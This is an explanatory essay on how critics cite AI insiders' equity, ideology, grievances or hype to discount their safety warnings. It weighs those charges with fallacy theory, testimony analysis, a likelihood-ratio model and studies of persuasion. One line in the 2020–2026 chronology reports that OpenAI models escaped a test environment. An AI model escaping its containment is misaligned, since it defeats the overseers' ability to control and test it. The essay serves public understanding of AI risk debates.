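# How the motives of AI company insiders are used to discount their warnings

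## What insider warnings are and why motives come up

An insider warning is a public statement by a current or former employee of an AI company that the technology, or the company's handling of it, is dangerous. Some come from chief scientists, others from researchers a few months into the job. They appear in resignation posts, open letters and interviews, and their subjects range from a skipped product test to human extinction. The best known come from staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; and Google, including its laboratory Google DeepMind.

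An insider here is a current or former employee of an AI developer who speaks from access that outsiders lack, and people listen to insiders because of that access. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how adequate their safeguards are and how serious various risks are. They added that the companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, so employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable".

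The same access makes insiders' warnings hard to check. Newspaper readers cannot rerun the company's tests or sit in on its meetings, but they can examine the speaker, so the conversation quickly shifts from what the person said to who they are, who pays them and what they want.

### Reports, judgements and forecasts

Most warnings mix claims that outsiders can check to very different degrees.

A report is a claim about an event that the speaker saw or learned of at work. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's model GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft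 denied it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by the *New Yorker*. The further claim that the test bypassed a safety board the two companies had set up together rests on the reporting, not on Microsoft's confirmation. Documents and other witnesses can settle claims of this kind, and they largely settled this one.

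A judgement is an assessment of how the company behaves. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets this line beside later resignations. Knowing how much computing power the safety teams received, or how many launches went ahead over their objections, would help in assessing Leike's judgement. But two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree about whether safety had taken a back seat, because they disagree about how much safety work is enough.

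A forecast concerns what has not happened yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), wrongly gave the figure as under 10 percent, so even the content of a forecast can need checking.

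The accuracy of Hubinger's forecast is harder to judge. If the decade passes safely, that won't disprove a forecast of slightly more than 10 percent, which left an almost 90 percent chance of a safe decade. Forecasters earn a record over many predictions. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, but outsiders can compare Hubinger's number with other people's. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is close to the second, though Nolan mentions no ten-year limit on the survey's question, and putting the same risk within one decade is a stronger claim.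 The comparison makes Hubinger look less eccentric among specialists, but it doesn't show whether the specialists are right.

A single warning can contain a report, a judgement and a forecast. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted a thread that was reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He reported that senior people voice fears in private that they soften for the press, judged that "Neither company is acting responsibly", and forecast systems that can soon "hack anything". A motive that would explain the judgement may have little to do with the report, which is one reason to separate the claims in a warning before asking about its author's motives.

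### Sincerity, competence and accuracy

Motive attribution means explaining a statement by what the speaker wants instead of by what the speaker observed. "He says the launch was rushed because they passed him over for promotion" is a motive attribution. Discounting is the further step of giving the statement less weight because some motive could explain it even if it were false. People can attribute a motive without discounting the statement, just as a doctor may know that a patient wants time off work and still believe the X-ray.

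In ordinary talk about credibility, people conflate sincerity, competence and accuracy. Speakers are sincere if they believe what they say, and competent if they had access to the facts and the ability to judge them. A statement is accurate if it is true or, in the case of a forecast, well calibrated.

Kokotajlo's remark about Bing shows that a speaker's honesty and competence are separate questions. He was passing on what "some employees believed", so a listener could be sure of his honesty and still wonder how much he or his colleagues knew. Examining his motives would not resolve that doubt. Conversely, a claim may be true even when a publicist repeats it for money with no idea whether it is.

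An insider's competence also varies with the kind of claim. An engineer who trains models is well placed to report that a test did not happen, but less well placed to judge whether a company's whole conduct is reckless, and may have no special skill at predicting when something will happen a decade from now. Even Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, changed his forecast. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton told the *New York Times* on leaving Google in 2023 that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did.

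### Shares, cliffs and promises of silence

Arguments about insiders' motives often concern their equity, meaning their part-ownership of the company. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) explains that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and that employees accept a lower salary at first in the hope of a large gain later.

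The promised shares become an employee's own over time, on a vesting schedule, and a "cliff" is the minimum time she must work before she owns any of them. Suppose a company promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years, in equal monthly portions, with a one-year cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. On her first anniversary she receives 1,200 shares, and after that 100 a month. The cliff can be shorter. Coxon told the news site Axios that Anthropic's cliff was six months and that he had left after four (*Scoop*, 2026).

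Unvested shares are pay that an employee would have earned by staying. Vested shares are pay already earned, which people normally expect to keep when they leave a company. The distinction matters when someone says that a critic "gave up equity", because the phrase covers both.

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement can also forbid a former employee from making criticisms based entirely on public facts. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign one that lasted for life. According to the part of the story quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging the agreement broke it, and staff who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

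Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). But Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should never have been in its documents. OpenAI dropped the policy after the press coverage.

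According to Sayidali and colleagues, American law generally protects private-sector whistleblowers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and much of what worries AI researchers is not yet illegal.

Confidentiality agreements and company shares make insiders' motives harder to judge. An insider who stays silent or speaks only in generalities may have nothing specific to report, or may be bound by a contract not to report it. Platformer found the charges of June 2024 thin but allowed that confidentiality agreements were one possible explanation. It expected readers to interpret the letter according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. An employee who holds shares loses money if a warning frightens investors but gains if it convinces them that the product is enormously powerful, so a critic can cite the same holding as a reason to trust the warning or to suspect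 it.

### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

Lichtenberg traces the main resignations from 2023 on, and Sayidali and colleagues the legal side of the story. The principal events are these:

- 2020: Timnit Gebru left Google's AI ethics team after a dispute with the company, a departure that Platformer describes as a firing.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, having left, as Gold and colleagues put it, over concerns about OpenAI's safety protocols.
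- Early May 2023: Hinton left Google in order to speak freely about risk.
- 30 May 2023: More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned five days later.
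- May 2024: Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned, and Vox published the exit terms.
- June 2024: The thirteen signatories released *A Right to Warn*.
- May 2025: Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.
- January 2026: OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, for reasons that the company called unrelated and that she disputes.
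- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril".
- July 2026: After OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigned, in a thread that drew more than 100 million views within days.
- 10 September 2026: News broke that three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill, prompted largely by that resignation, as LaCasse recounts in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

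### The four charges

Two labels, "effective altruist" and "doomer", come up constantly in replies to such warnings. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with each hour or dollar they give. Many of them work on malaria or animal welfare; others concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe should come first. Lichtenberg lists effective-altruist forums among the places where the idea of extinction by AI circulated for years before senators took it up. "Doomer" is a looser, mostly hostile word for anyone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Platformer used it in 2024 to describe how sceptics would see the open letter, and Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI doomlord". Plenty of effective altruists don't hold this view, and someone can hold it without any tie to the movement.

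Critics who question the motive behind a warning usually make one of four charges. The charge of ideology is that the speaker belongs to a movement that had already made up its mind about AI, and judges the company by that movement's doctrine. The charge of grievance is that the speaker lost a job, a promotion or an internal fight and wants to hurt the people who won. The charge of competitive positioning is that the warning helps some company in the market, perhaps by making a rival look reckless or by encouraging rules that smaller firms cannot afford to follow. The charge of hype is that talk of danger advertises the product, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics have interpreted AI companies' own statements about the threat this way.

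Some of these charges concern the speaker's sincerity, and others concern the speaker's reasoning. Critics who call a researcher an ideologue normally accept that the researcher believes the warning, but doubt the reasoning behind it. Critics who call the same warning hype are saying that the researcher, or the researcher's employer, does not really believe it. A charge of grievance can be about either, because an angry person may lie or may come to believe the worst in good faith. Evidence that answers one charge can therefore leave another unanswered. Proof that a researcher gave up a fortune would weaken the charge of hype, but a critic who alleges ideology might take it as confirmation. Whether the speaker is sincere and, if so, whether that makes the speaker right are separate questions.

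## How a source's motive can bear on whether a claim is true

One reply to all four charges is that motives are irrelevant, because what a person hopes to gain by warning about an AI system doesn't affect whether the system is dangerous. On this view, dismissing the warning because of the person's motives commits what logicians call the genetic fallacy, which the textbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes as drawing a conclusion about a claim solely from its origin. How someone came to hold a belief may be worth knowing, but it need not settle whether the belief is true.

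Judging a claim by the person it comes from is usually called ad hominem, Latin for "to the person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry describes an abusive form, in which a critic rejects a view because its author has some bad quality, and a circumstantial form, in which the critic alleges that the author has an interest in the view and no good evidence for it. Its example of the circumstantial form involves studies by industrialists who find that pollution from their own factories is within the law. Readers may suspect the studies because the findings suit the industrialists, but the studies may still be sound.

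C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian essayist, coined the word "Bulverism", after an imaginary founder, for a habit he found very common: assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so. Lewis's rule, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". In his example, studying a man's psychology can't show whether his claim to a large bank balance is wishful thinking. Someone has to check the arithmetic, and his psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong. Lewis also complained that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes, in a line that a reader quotes in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Both sides of the argument about AI can do this. An investor can say that a researcher warns about AI because of the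 people she associates with, and she can answer that he dismisses the warning because of the shares he owns, without either of them discussing AI itself.

Lewis's rule works well for sums because anyone can do them, but it works less well in a trial. Suppose a witness swears that she saw the accused leave a building, and the defence shows that a business rival of the accused paid the witness's rent that month. The jurors can't go back and watch the door, so any sensible juror would take the payment into account.

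The philosopher Douglas Walton held in *Media Argumentation*, as Scientific American reports, that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when the criticism bears on the point at issue. Walton also attached critical questions to each common type of argument. Someone who appeals to an expert, for instance, has to say whether the person is an expert and was speaking as one. For an accusation of bias, the matching questions would be whether the speaker has the alleged interest, since a critic who owns no shares cannot be protecting them, and whether that interest could have affected this particular claim.

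The logician John Woods is more lenient, arguing in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that most of the textbook fallacies are "benign strategies" for reasoners with limited mental resources. Nobody has time to investigate every claim, and doubt about the speaker is a quick way to decide which ones to look into. This is a good defence of using suspicion to decide what to check, but a weaker defence of using it in place of checking, as critics of insiders often do.

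### Arguments and testimony

The juror and the person doing the sum have different kinds of evidence. A listener can inspect the support given in an argument, but accepting testimony means taking the speaker's word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, explained the difference in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener with nothing else to go on gives the geologist's statement a 90 percent chance of being true and the delinquent's 10 percent. Both then give full and equally good technical arguments, and the listener, who knows enough to follow them, checks the references and finds them in order. The geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

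Yudkowsky explains the change with a chain of causes. A claim's truth tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that the claim is true, but only because it suggests that good arguments exist. He compares this to a garden sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. The fact that it is night is some evidence that the pavement is slippery, but someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the hour. In the same way, knowing the argument "screens off" the expert's belief, which means that the belief adds no further evidence about the claim.

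A speaker's motive matters little when readers can check the argument themselves. Suppose an engineer argues from published test results that a model can write working malware. Readers who can follow her argument lose very little by ignoring how she feels about her old manager. If she says instead that she watched the model do it in an unpublished test, her word is all they have, and her feelings about the manager become relevant. Documents can later remove the need to rely on a speaker's word. Once Microsoft had confirmed that it tried out GPT-4 on Bing users in India, Daniel Kokotajlo's opinion of OpenAI no longer mattered to whether the trial took place.

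Yudkowsky concedes that listeners can never do without authority entirely. A leading expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and judging a single step may take intuitions built over thirty years of practice. Because listeners may not know all the evidence, a speaker's motives can matter too. Yudkowsky's result holds only if the speaker has given the best case available and included everything that went into it, and a person with a stake in the conclusion may leave out whatever undermines it. The argument can then mislead even if every reference is accurate. Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source should interact, so the same words can deserve different weight from different people.

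The distinction is awkward for insiders because the part of their warnings that outsiders most want is testimony. Outsiders can make and assess a general argument that competition makes companies careless, but they need insiders to tell them what happened inside a company.

### Three ways for testimony to fail

*Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (Schum, 2005) divides a witness's credibility into three attributes, which help specify what a motive might damage. Veracity, or sincerity, is whether the witness believes what she says. Objectivity is whether she based that belief on the evidence of her senses rather than on what she expected or wanted to be true. Observational sensitivity is how good her senses were at the time and how good the conditions were for using them. Schum, a professor of engineering and law, tested this scheme against legal practice. In more than fifty treatises, he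 found 24 questions that lawyers ask to attack or support a witness's credibility, and each fit at least one of the three attributes.

A motive can lead a witness to lie or to believe something she did not see. Imagine two employees who both resent the head of their department. One invents a story that the department skipped a safety test. The other notices that the paperwork is late and concludes in good faith, but wrongly, that nobody ran the test. An oath or a large personal sacrifice might correctly persuade listeners that the second employee is not lying, but her story would still be false.

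Schum treats competence separately and divides it into access and understanding. He had read intelligence documents in which a source's good access was the reason given for believing the source, and he calls this "an open invitation to inferential miscarriage". A person with access has the chance to learn the truth, but she may not have learned it, or may not have repeated what she learned. Journalists make the same mistake when they present a person's job title at an AI company as reason enough to believe everything that person says.

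Second-hand testimony, such as Kokotajlo's remark about Bing, is harder to assess because each person in the chain has their own veracity, objectivity and sensitivity. In *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services handle informants, Aviezer Tucker gives the simple rule of multiplying the reliabilities together. If a colleague passes on information with a reliability of 0.5, and an excellent source repeats it with a reliability of 0.9, the result has a reliability of 0.45, so the last speaker's honesty cannot make up for an unreliable source earlier in the chain.

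### The likelihood ratio

A listener can use probability theory to work out how much a doubtful motive should count. Giulio D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010) states that the final odds equal the initial odds multiplied by a factor for the new evidence. When the evidence is a warning, that factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the danger is real, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

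Two of the formula's inputs, the hit rate and the false-positive rate, come from experiments that Schum describes, in which people listen for faint sounds against background noise and some trials contain only noise. The hit rate is how often they report a sound when there is one, and the false-positive rate is how often they report one when there is none. Schum notes that these listeners have no motive to lie. Insiders may have one, so a formula for warnings must also account for that possibility.

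*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a reliable source always tells the truth, while an unreliable one affirms a claim with some fixed probability whether or not it is true. The fixed probability represents a listener's ignorance of how an unreliable person decides what to say, not a belief that real people answer at random. It also captures the essential feature of a motivated warning, which is that it comes from the motive rather than the facts. For AI insiders, it makes sense to keep the model's unreliable source and replace the perfect truth-teller with someone honest but fallible.

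Let s be the probability that the source is sincere. A sincere source warns with probability h if the danger is real and f if it is not. An insincere source warns with probability b either way.

If the danger is real, a warning can arise in two ways. The source may be sincere and give it, which has probability s·h, or may be insincere and give it, which has probability (1 − s)·b. If the danger is not real, the corresponding probabilities are s·f and (1 − s)·b. Adding each pair and dividing the first total by the second gives

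**likelihood ratio = [s·h + (1 − s)·b] / [s·f + (1 − s)·b]**

In an invented example, a sincere insider warns 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 30 percent of the time when it isn't (h = 0.8, f = 0.3). An insincere insider warns half the time whether or not the danger is real (b = 0.5). Before hearing a warning, the listener gives the danger a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9.

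| Probability that the source is sincere (s) | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 22.9% |

A listener who is certain that the source is insincere stays at 10 percent, but one who gives sincerity even odds should still move to about 15 percent. It is therefore reasonable to discount a warning, but ignoring it requires near certainty that the speaker is insincere. Critics who point to a possible motive have seldom shown anything close to that.

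Even complete trust raises the listener's probability of danger only to 22.9 percent. When s is 1, the formula reduces to h/f, here 0.8 divided by 0.3, which only better judgement by the source can raise. If the sincere source gave false alarms only 5 percent of the time, the ratio under full trust would be 16 and the probability of danger would rise to 64 percent. A listener who only half trusted this more careful source would still reach 20.8 percent, almost as high as with complete trust in the less careful one. An insider's judgement therefore often matters more than the honesty people argue about.

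The value of b matters as well. With s still at one half, suppose that insincere people warn 90 percent of the time because warnings bring fame or investment. The probability after a warning is then 13.6 percent. If they warn only 5 percent of the time because speaking up would hurt them badly, the probability is about 21 percent. Doubts about sincerity matter much less when few people would fake a warning, which is the reasoning behind treating a sacrifice as a sign of sincerity.

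### Why listeners disagree about the speaker

So far the listener has set s before hearing the warning, but hearing it should change s. Merdes and colleagues start from the idea that a listener who does not know how reliable a source is should revise their beliefs about both the claim and the source at once. Someone who strongly doubts that vaccines cause autism, and then hears an acquaintance say that they do, has some reason to consider the acquaintance less reliable.

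With the invented numbers, a listener who thinks the danger is 10 percent likely expects a sincere insider to warn 35 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) and an insincere one 50 percent of the time. This listener expects more warnings from insincere insiders, so hearing one should lower their confidence in the speaker's sincerity from 50 percent to 41. A second listener, who thinks the danger is 50 percent likely, expects a sincere insider to warn 55 percent of the time, so the same warning should raise their confidence from 50 percent to 52. Neither has learned anything about the speaker's finances or friends, and they now disagree about her honesty because they already disagreed about AI.

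This may be why arguments about motive rarely persuade anybody. It also creates a risk that a sceptic will count the same prior belief twice. The 15.3 percent in the table already allows for the chance that the speaker is insincere, but a sceptic might hear the warning, decide that only a fraud would say such a thing, and apply the formula again with a lower s. However, agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility that one of them lost, as Lydia McGrew notes in *Low prior probability and witness reliability*.

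### What each charge would have to prove

The four charges concern different terms of the formula. Critics who allege hype are saying that s is low. Those who allege competitive positioning add that b is high, because the company profits from alarm whether or not the danger is real. This second point matters only to the extent that the speaker is insincere. When s is 1, b drops out of the formula, so a researcher who sincerely believes a warning is as good a witness when it helps her employer as when it hurts. She may have examined a profitable belief too little, but that objection concerns f.

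The charge of ideology is directly a complaint about f, the rate at which an insider warns when there is no danger. A sincere zealot might warn 95 percent of the time when there is a danger and 85 percent of the time when there isn't. The ratio is 1.12, so her warning raises a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to only 11. A warning from the half-trusted insider in the table, who may well be lying, is stronger evidence. The zealot's warning is weak evidence even though it is sincere, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of fire. To find out whether an insider is like this, listeners should look for occasions when she examined a system and said it was fine. Even a zealot may be reliable about whether a particular test took place on a particular day.

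Grievance can lower s or raise f, and critics who allege it should say which they mean.

Ideology raises another difficulty when several people give the same warning. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, as D'Agostini explains, so three independent warnings, each with a ratio of 1.63, would raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 10 percent to about 32 percent. If all three speakers took their view from the same circle of friends, the second and third warnings add much less. Agreement is stronger evidence when the reports are detailed. Tucker imagines asking two independent people to guess a seven-digit code that neither can remember. Neither is a reliable source, but if they give the same number, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million. Two former employees who separately describe the same cancelled test, with the same date and the same excuse, support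 each other in this way even if both are bitter, provided that neither heard the story from the other or from a common source. They would not support each other in this way by separately saying that AI is very dangerous, because a yes-or-no warning contains too little detail for the agreement to be surprising.

Fully proving any of these charges would not show that the danger is unreal. The top of the formula minus the bottom is s·(h − f), which cannot be negative as long as sincere people are at least as likely to warn about real dangers as about imaginary ones. The ratio therefore cannot fall below 1. A bad motive can at most lower the listener's estimate to the 10 percent they started with. Going below 10 percent takes other evidence, such as a test result or a flaw in the argument, or else a source planted to deceive.

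The assumption that an insincere person warns equally often whether or not the danger is real fails for a planted source. If an adversary wants the listener to believe falsehoods, the source will warn more often when there is no danger, perhaps 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when there is one. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so a listener who knows the source is planted should lower their estimate of the danger's probability from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. For a warning to count against the danger in this way, the source must know the truth and gain specifically from the listener getting it wrong. A grudge is not enough, because a resentful engineer would gladly report a real danger.

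## How listeners discount a speaker they think has a motive

The likelihood ratio measures how much a doubtful motive should weaken a warning. Psychologists have studied for decades how much it does so in practice. The speakers in their studies have been politicians, scientists, criminals and aid workers rather than AI researchers, so the results apply to AI insiders only by analogy.

### Kelley's discounting principle

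Much of this research starts from the discounting principle of Harold Kelley, a social psychologist who studied how ordinary people explain events. According to the principle, which DiVitto and McArthur (1978) quote in its 1973 wording, people give one cause less credit for an effect if they can see other plausible causes. Real danger may prompt a warning about AI, but so may the speaker's politics or a quarrel with a manager. A listener who knows about the quarrel can explain the warning without assuming that the danger is real.

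Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010) give an example in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, a review of theories of discounting. Scientists who receive a hostile review of their paper may decide that the reviewer disliked it because he has a rival theory, which lets them avoid thinking that the paper was bad.

Psychologists disagree about how common discounting is. In 1998 John McClure pointed out that many experiments had used a single scale, with the person at one end and the situation at the other. Participants who gave more credit to one cause had to give less to the other, whatever they thought, and many discounting effects disappeared once researchers removed this flaw. Khemlani and Oppenheimer accept that people don't discount in every situation, but they still call the habit pervasive because it appears in young children and in experiments designed to avoid that flaw.

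Kelley's account of why people discount has held up less well. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* proposes instead that people look for the smallest set of causes that would be enough to explain an event, then ignore the rest. Participants who learned that one cause had definitely influenced an event thought it less likely that another had too. This tendency weakened when the experimenters gave them more reason to try hard and confronted them with their own discounting. If the proposed explanation is right, a reader who attributes a resignation to a grudge may ignore the danger without judging how likely it is.

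### Suspecting bias and suspecting dishonesty

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on whether it matters which motive listeners suspect. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, reports that participants read about a small town in the American West whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. The experimenters worded the dispute so that participants began neutral. They then had participants read part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

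Some participants learned whether the lawyer had earlier ties to industry or to environmental interests. If he had environmental ties, they expected a *knowledge bias*, meaning that his understanding of the facts was slanted. Other participants learned whether his audience was company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. If the audience favoured the environmental side, they expected a *reporting bias*, meaning that he might not say what he thought. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive when the lawyer said what participants expected. However, participants who suspected a knowledge bias still thought him sincere, while those who suspected a reporting bias did not.

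Critics who call an AI insider ideological allege a knowledge bias, and those who accuse the insider of hype allege a reporting bias. A researcher who criticises her own employer surprises listeners who expect employees to protect the company, and her statement can seem brave to them. If she also belongs to the effective altruism movement, the same statement can seem predictable to listeners who suspect ideology.

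More recently, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) supported the distinction in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*. They argue that seeing someone as biased differs from seeing them as untrustworthy and has its own effect on persuasion. In one of their experiments, 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers. Courthouse News reports Wallace's example of a grandmother who calls her grandson the best soccer player around, and whom most people think is honest but don't believe.

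Speakers tend to be more persuasive when they take a position listeners don't expect. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter from Rozenberg Quarterly. Wood cites the experiment among nine studies in which speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest and changed more minds. She notes that the effect did not always appear. In one 1968 study, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker listeners knew nothing about. Audiences also seem to find speakers who argue against their own interest about as persuasive as speakers who have no interest in the matter.

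Wood also predicted that the benefit would vanish when a speaker's position was far from the listener's. A listener who finds a conclusion absurd may refuse to believe that facts led anyone to it, even a speaker with a motive to say the opposite. If she was right, sceptics will give less credit for candour to a former employee who forecasts human extinction than to one who describes a skipped safety test.

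Attention and memory also affect how much listeners discount a speaker. Chaiken (1980) distinguished listeners who work through a message's arguments from those who rely on quick cues such as who is speaking. The speaker's likeability made no difference to listeners who felt highly involved in the topic. The study tested likeability rather than motive, but its result suggests that attacks on a speaker work best on people who aren't following the argument closely. In an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but over time they stopped connecting the material with its source. An attack on an insider's motives may likewise lose its effect sooner than the warning does.

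### Overestimating self-interest and bias in others

To discount a warning by the right amount, a listener needs some idea of how strongly the suspected motive affects people. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner argued in 1998 that people overestimate how much self-interest affects what others think and do. They compared participants' own attitudes and intentions with participants' guesses about other people's.

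Brick and colleagues (2021) replicated this finding in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, a preregistered repeat of parts of the original work with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. According to FORRT's *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, participants overestimated how much payment would affect people's willingness to donate blood and how much being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy.

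One weakness of the blood donation result is that the "actual" figure is what people say they would do. Some may overstate their willingness to donate for nothing, in which case the guesses about others are less cynical than they look. The smoking result is harder to explain away, because it rests on how far smokers' and non-smokers' views really differ. It suggests that owning shares in an AI company predicts a person's views on regulating it less well than most people would assume. That applies to investors who dismiss the danger as well as to employees who warn of it.

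People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross reported this pattern from three studies in *The bias blind spot* (2002). In one study, participants thought a peer was biased for explaining a test result in a self-serving way, but considered their own equally self-serving explanations unbiased. Other participants, who had rated themselves better than average, insisted that their ratings were objective even after reading how this bias could have affected them.

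In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with a total of 969 people. Participants again rated themselves less prone to bias than others, by one standard deviation, a large effect, but FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot* lists the result as mixed. Participants also claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the original experiments had not found, although this gap was smaller than the one for biases.

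*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two reasons for the blind spot. People look for their own bias through introspection, which often doesn't reveal it. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. The second reason resembles the calculation in which a listener lost confidence in the speaker after hearing a warning about a danger the listener thought unlikely. That listener made no mistake, but the people Pronin describes do, because they don't apply the same suspicion to themselves.

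### Allegations against scientists

Many classic experiments compare stock sources, such as a Princeton professor and a local high-school class. This leaves it unclear which of their many differences affected the audience, as *When Do Sources Persuade* (2022) points out. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) avoided the problem by keeping the scientist and the claim the same and changing a single sentence.

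They gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. The test claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have firm views on them. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Half of these claims appeared alone. Each of the others came with an extra sentence, for instance that the study had no control group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. Students rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale and were told not to rate the researcher. The team then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83.

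The table shows how far each kind of sentence moved the average rating against the claim, in points on the scale.

| Added sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a design flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
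| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A conflict of interest and fabrication in unrelated earlier work each hurt a claim about as much as a flaw in the evidence. The differences among the top four rows were not statistically significant in either experiment, and neither attack on competence had a significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the data to do the most damage. The second experiment found the same pattern in a more varied group, though the same team ran it. The experiments could still have missed a modest difference between two of the top four rows, especially among the 199 adults.

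Many Americans doubt scientists' impartiality even before anyone accuses them of bias. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports polling in which 53 percent agreed that scientists give the public unbiased conclusions about their area of inquiry, 22 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. The question was about scientists in general, and people might well be more suspicious of AI company staff, whose shares give them an obvious financial interest.

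### Whether listeners discount too much

Psychologists disagree about whether people discount the right amount. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite some researchers who think people discount too little, others who think they discount too much, and one who thinks they get it about right.

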